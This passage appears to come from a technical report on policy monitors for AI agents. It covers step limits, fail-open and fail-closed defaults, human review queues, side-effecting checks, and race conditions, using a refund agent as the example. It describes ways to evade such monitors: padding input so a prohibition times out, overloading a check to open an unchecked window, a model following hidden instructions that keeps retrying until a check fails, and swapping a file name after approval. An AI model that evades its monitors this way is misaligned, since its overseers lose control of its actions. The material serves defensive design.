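An estimate can also be too high. Red Hat describes a case in which the estimator ignored the declared maximum length of certain fields. It estimated that harmless rules would need a very large amount of computation, and users couldn't add those rules until developers corrected the estimator.

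### How a limit changes the policy

A limit guarantees an answer, but the answer may differ from the one that the rules give. Suppose a policy permits a refund if the day's refunds stay within a total budget. To add them up, the engine needs four steps for each earlier refund, and the company has set a limit of 10,000 steps:

| Earlier refunds today | Steps needed | Total within budget? | Verdict under the limit |
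|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 9,600 | Yes | Allow |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | Yes | Deny |

The rules permit the second refund, but the engine refuses it because it stops at 10,000 steps. In effect, the step limit caps refunds at 2,500 a day, although nobody wrote that rule. The cap would change if a new version of the engine needed three steps per refund instead of four, even with the same policy text.

If the engine denies every request whose check reaches the limit, the limited policy permits only requests that the original policy also permits. A proof that the original never permits an unapproved refund over 500 therefore still applies to the limited policy. A proof that the original permits every properly approved refund does not, because the engine may deny such a refund when its check reaches the limit.

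This reasoning holds only if the limit cancels the whole evaluation. An engine could instead cancel only the rule that ran too long and continue with the others, as Cedar does with rules that produce errors. If a prohibition then needed 12,000 steps, the engine would drop it and allow a refund that the policy forbids. An attacker could cause this by filling the request with data that makes the prohibition slow to evaluate.

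In theory, a fixed step limit even makes the policy analysable, because a program can read only a limited part of its input in 10,000 steps. But there can be far too many cases to check one by one, as with an access matrix of fixed size.

### When a check fails

If a check reaches its limit, crashes or loses contact with a service, the monitor has to act without a verdict. It can fail closed and deny the action, *fail open* and allow it, or ask a person.

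The documented defaults mostly deny the request when a policy check cannot be completed. Red Hat's *Chapter 6. ValidatingAdmissionPolicy* describes a Kubernetes setting that can be "Fail", the default, or "Ignore". Google's instructions for connecting its judge to the gateway set `failOpen` to false.

If a check fails closed, the service fails whenever the check does. A check that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and Ana's agent can't issue refunds during that time. If the check depends on three services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, it is unavailable for about 130 minutes. Kubernetes avoids some of this downtime by evaluating its expressions inside the server that receives the requests, so they work whenever that server does.

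Failing open avoids the interruption, but the agent then works unchecked for the same 43 minutes. An attacker who can overload the check can choose when those minutes occur, and a model that follows hidden instructions can keep retrying until a check fails. Failing open suits actions that do little harm and that staff can reverse, such as adding a note to a customer's file, as long as the monitor records what it let through.

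Denying an action is safe only if nothing bad happens when the agent doesn't act. One rule that o1 wrote for the self-driving car made it brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, which could cause an accident. If Ana's agent tries to freeze an account that a thief is emptying, and a failed check blocks the freeze, the thief can keep taking money.

Asking a person allows legitimate work to continue without leaving it unchecked, but the agent has to wait. Wang and colleagues give no figure for this delay in AgentSpec because it depends on how quickly the user responds. Staff may also get more requests than they can review carefully. If the company handles 1,000 refunds a day and 1% of the checks reach their limit, staff have ten extra cases to review. If the engine goes down for a day, they have 1,000 and will probably start approving refunds without reading them. A company that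 relies on people therefore also needs to limit the queue and have the monitor deny any requests beyond that limit.

The software also has to support such a pause. In Microsoft's draft, the standard component that intercepts tool calls denies any call for which the policy requires human approval. Developers who want the agent to wait for an answer have to add that step themselves.

### Side effects and facts that change

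A Cedar rule can't change anything, so it is safe to run twice, but ordinary code may not be. Suppose a Python function both checks whether Chloe's approval is unused and marks it as used. If the connection fails before the verdict arrives, the monitor tries again, finds the approval used, and refuses a valid refund. A dry run, which should have no effect, would also use up the approval.

The check should therefore only read data, and the payment system should mark the approval as used in the same atomic step as the payment. A language without file or network access can enforce the read-only rule. For scripts that have to change files, running them on a disposable copy, as Tether does, also prevents half-finished changes.

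Outside data creates another problem, because it can change during the evaluation. Suppose a check first asks the approval system whether Chloe has approved r17, and then asks the directory whether she is above Ana:

| Time | Event | What the check reads |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Chloe's approval is valid, but she isn't above Ana | Approval: yes |
| 10:00:01 | Chloe withdraws her approval | |
| 10:00:02 | A reorganisation places Chloe above Ana | |
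| 10:00:03 | | Above Ana: yes |

The check permits the refund because both answers were correct when it received them, but the two conditions were never true at the same time. The monitor can reduce this risk by collecting the facts before the evaluation starts and passing the engine a fixed copy. The copy prevents this error only if all the facts come from the same moment, which is difficult to ensure when they are in separate systems.

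*KEP-2876*, the proposal that brought Common Expression Language into Kubernetes, uses separate programs for checks that need a network request. This keeps slow and changing data out of the expressions, but the programs need their own timeouts and rule for failures.

Even a consistent copy can become outdated between the verdict and the action. For example, an attacker can wait until a check has approved the file name `report.txt`, then make that name point to the payroll file. According to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch*, Rex reduces this danger by using file descriptors where possible. A file descriptor refers to a file that is already open, so changing what the name points to doesn't affect it.

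Refunds need a similar link between the check and the action. The monitor can send the payment system the version number of the approval the engine read, and the payment system can refuse to pay if that number has changed. If Chloe withdraws her approval after the verdict but before the payment, r17 stays unpaid.
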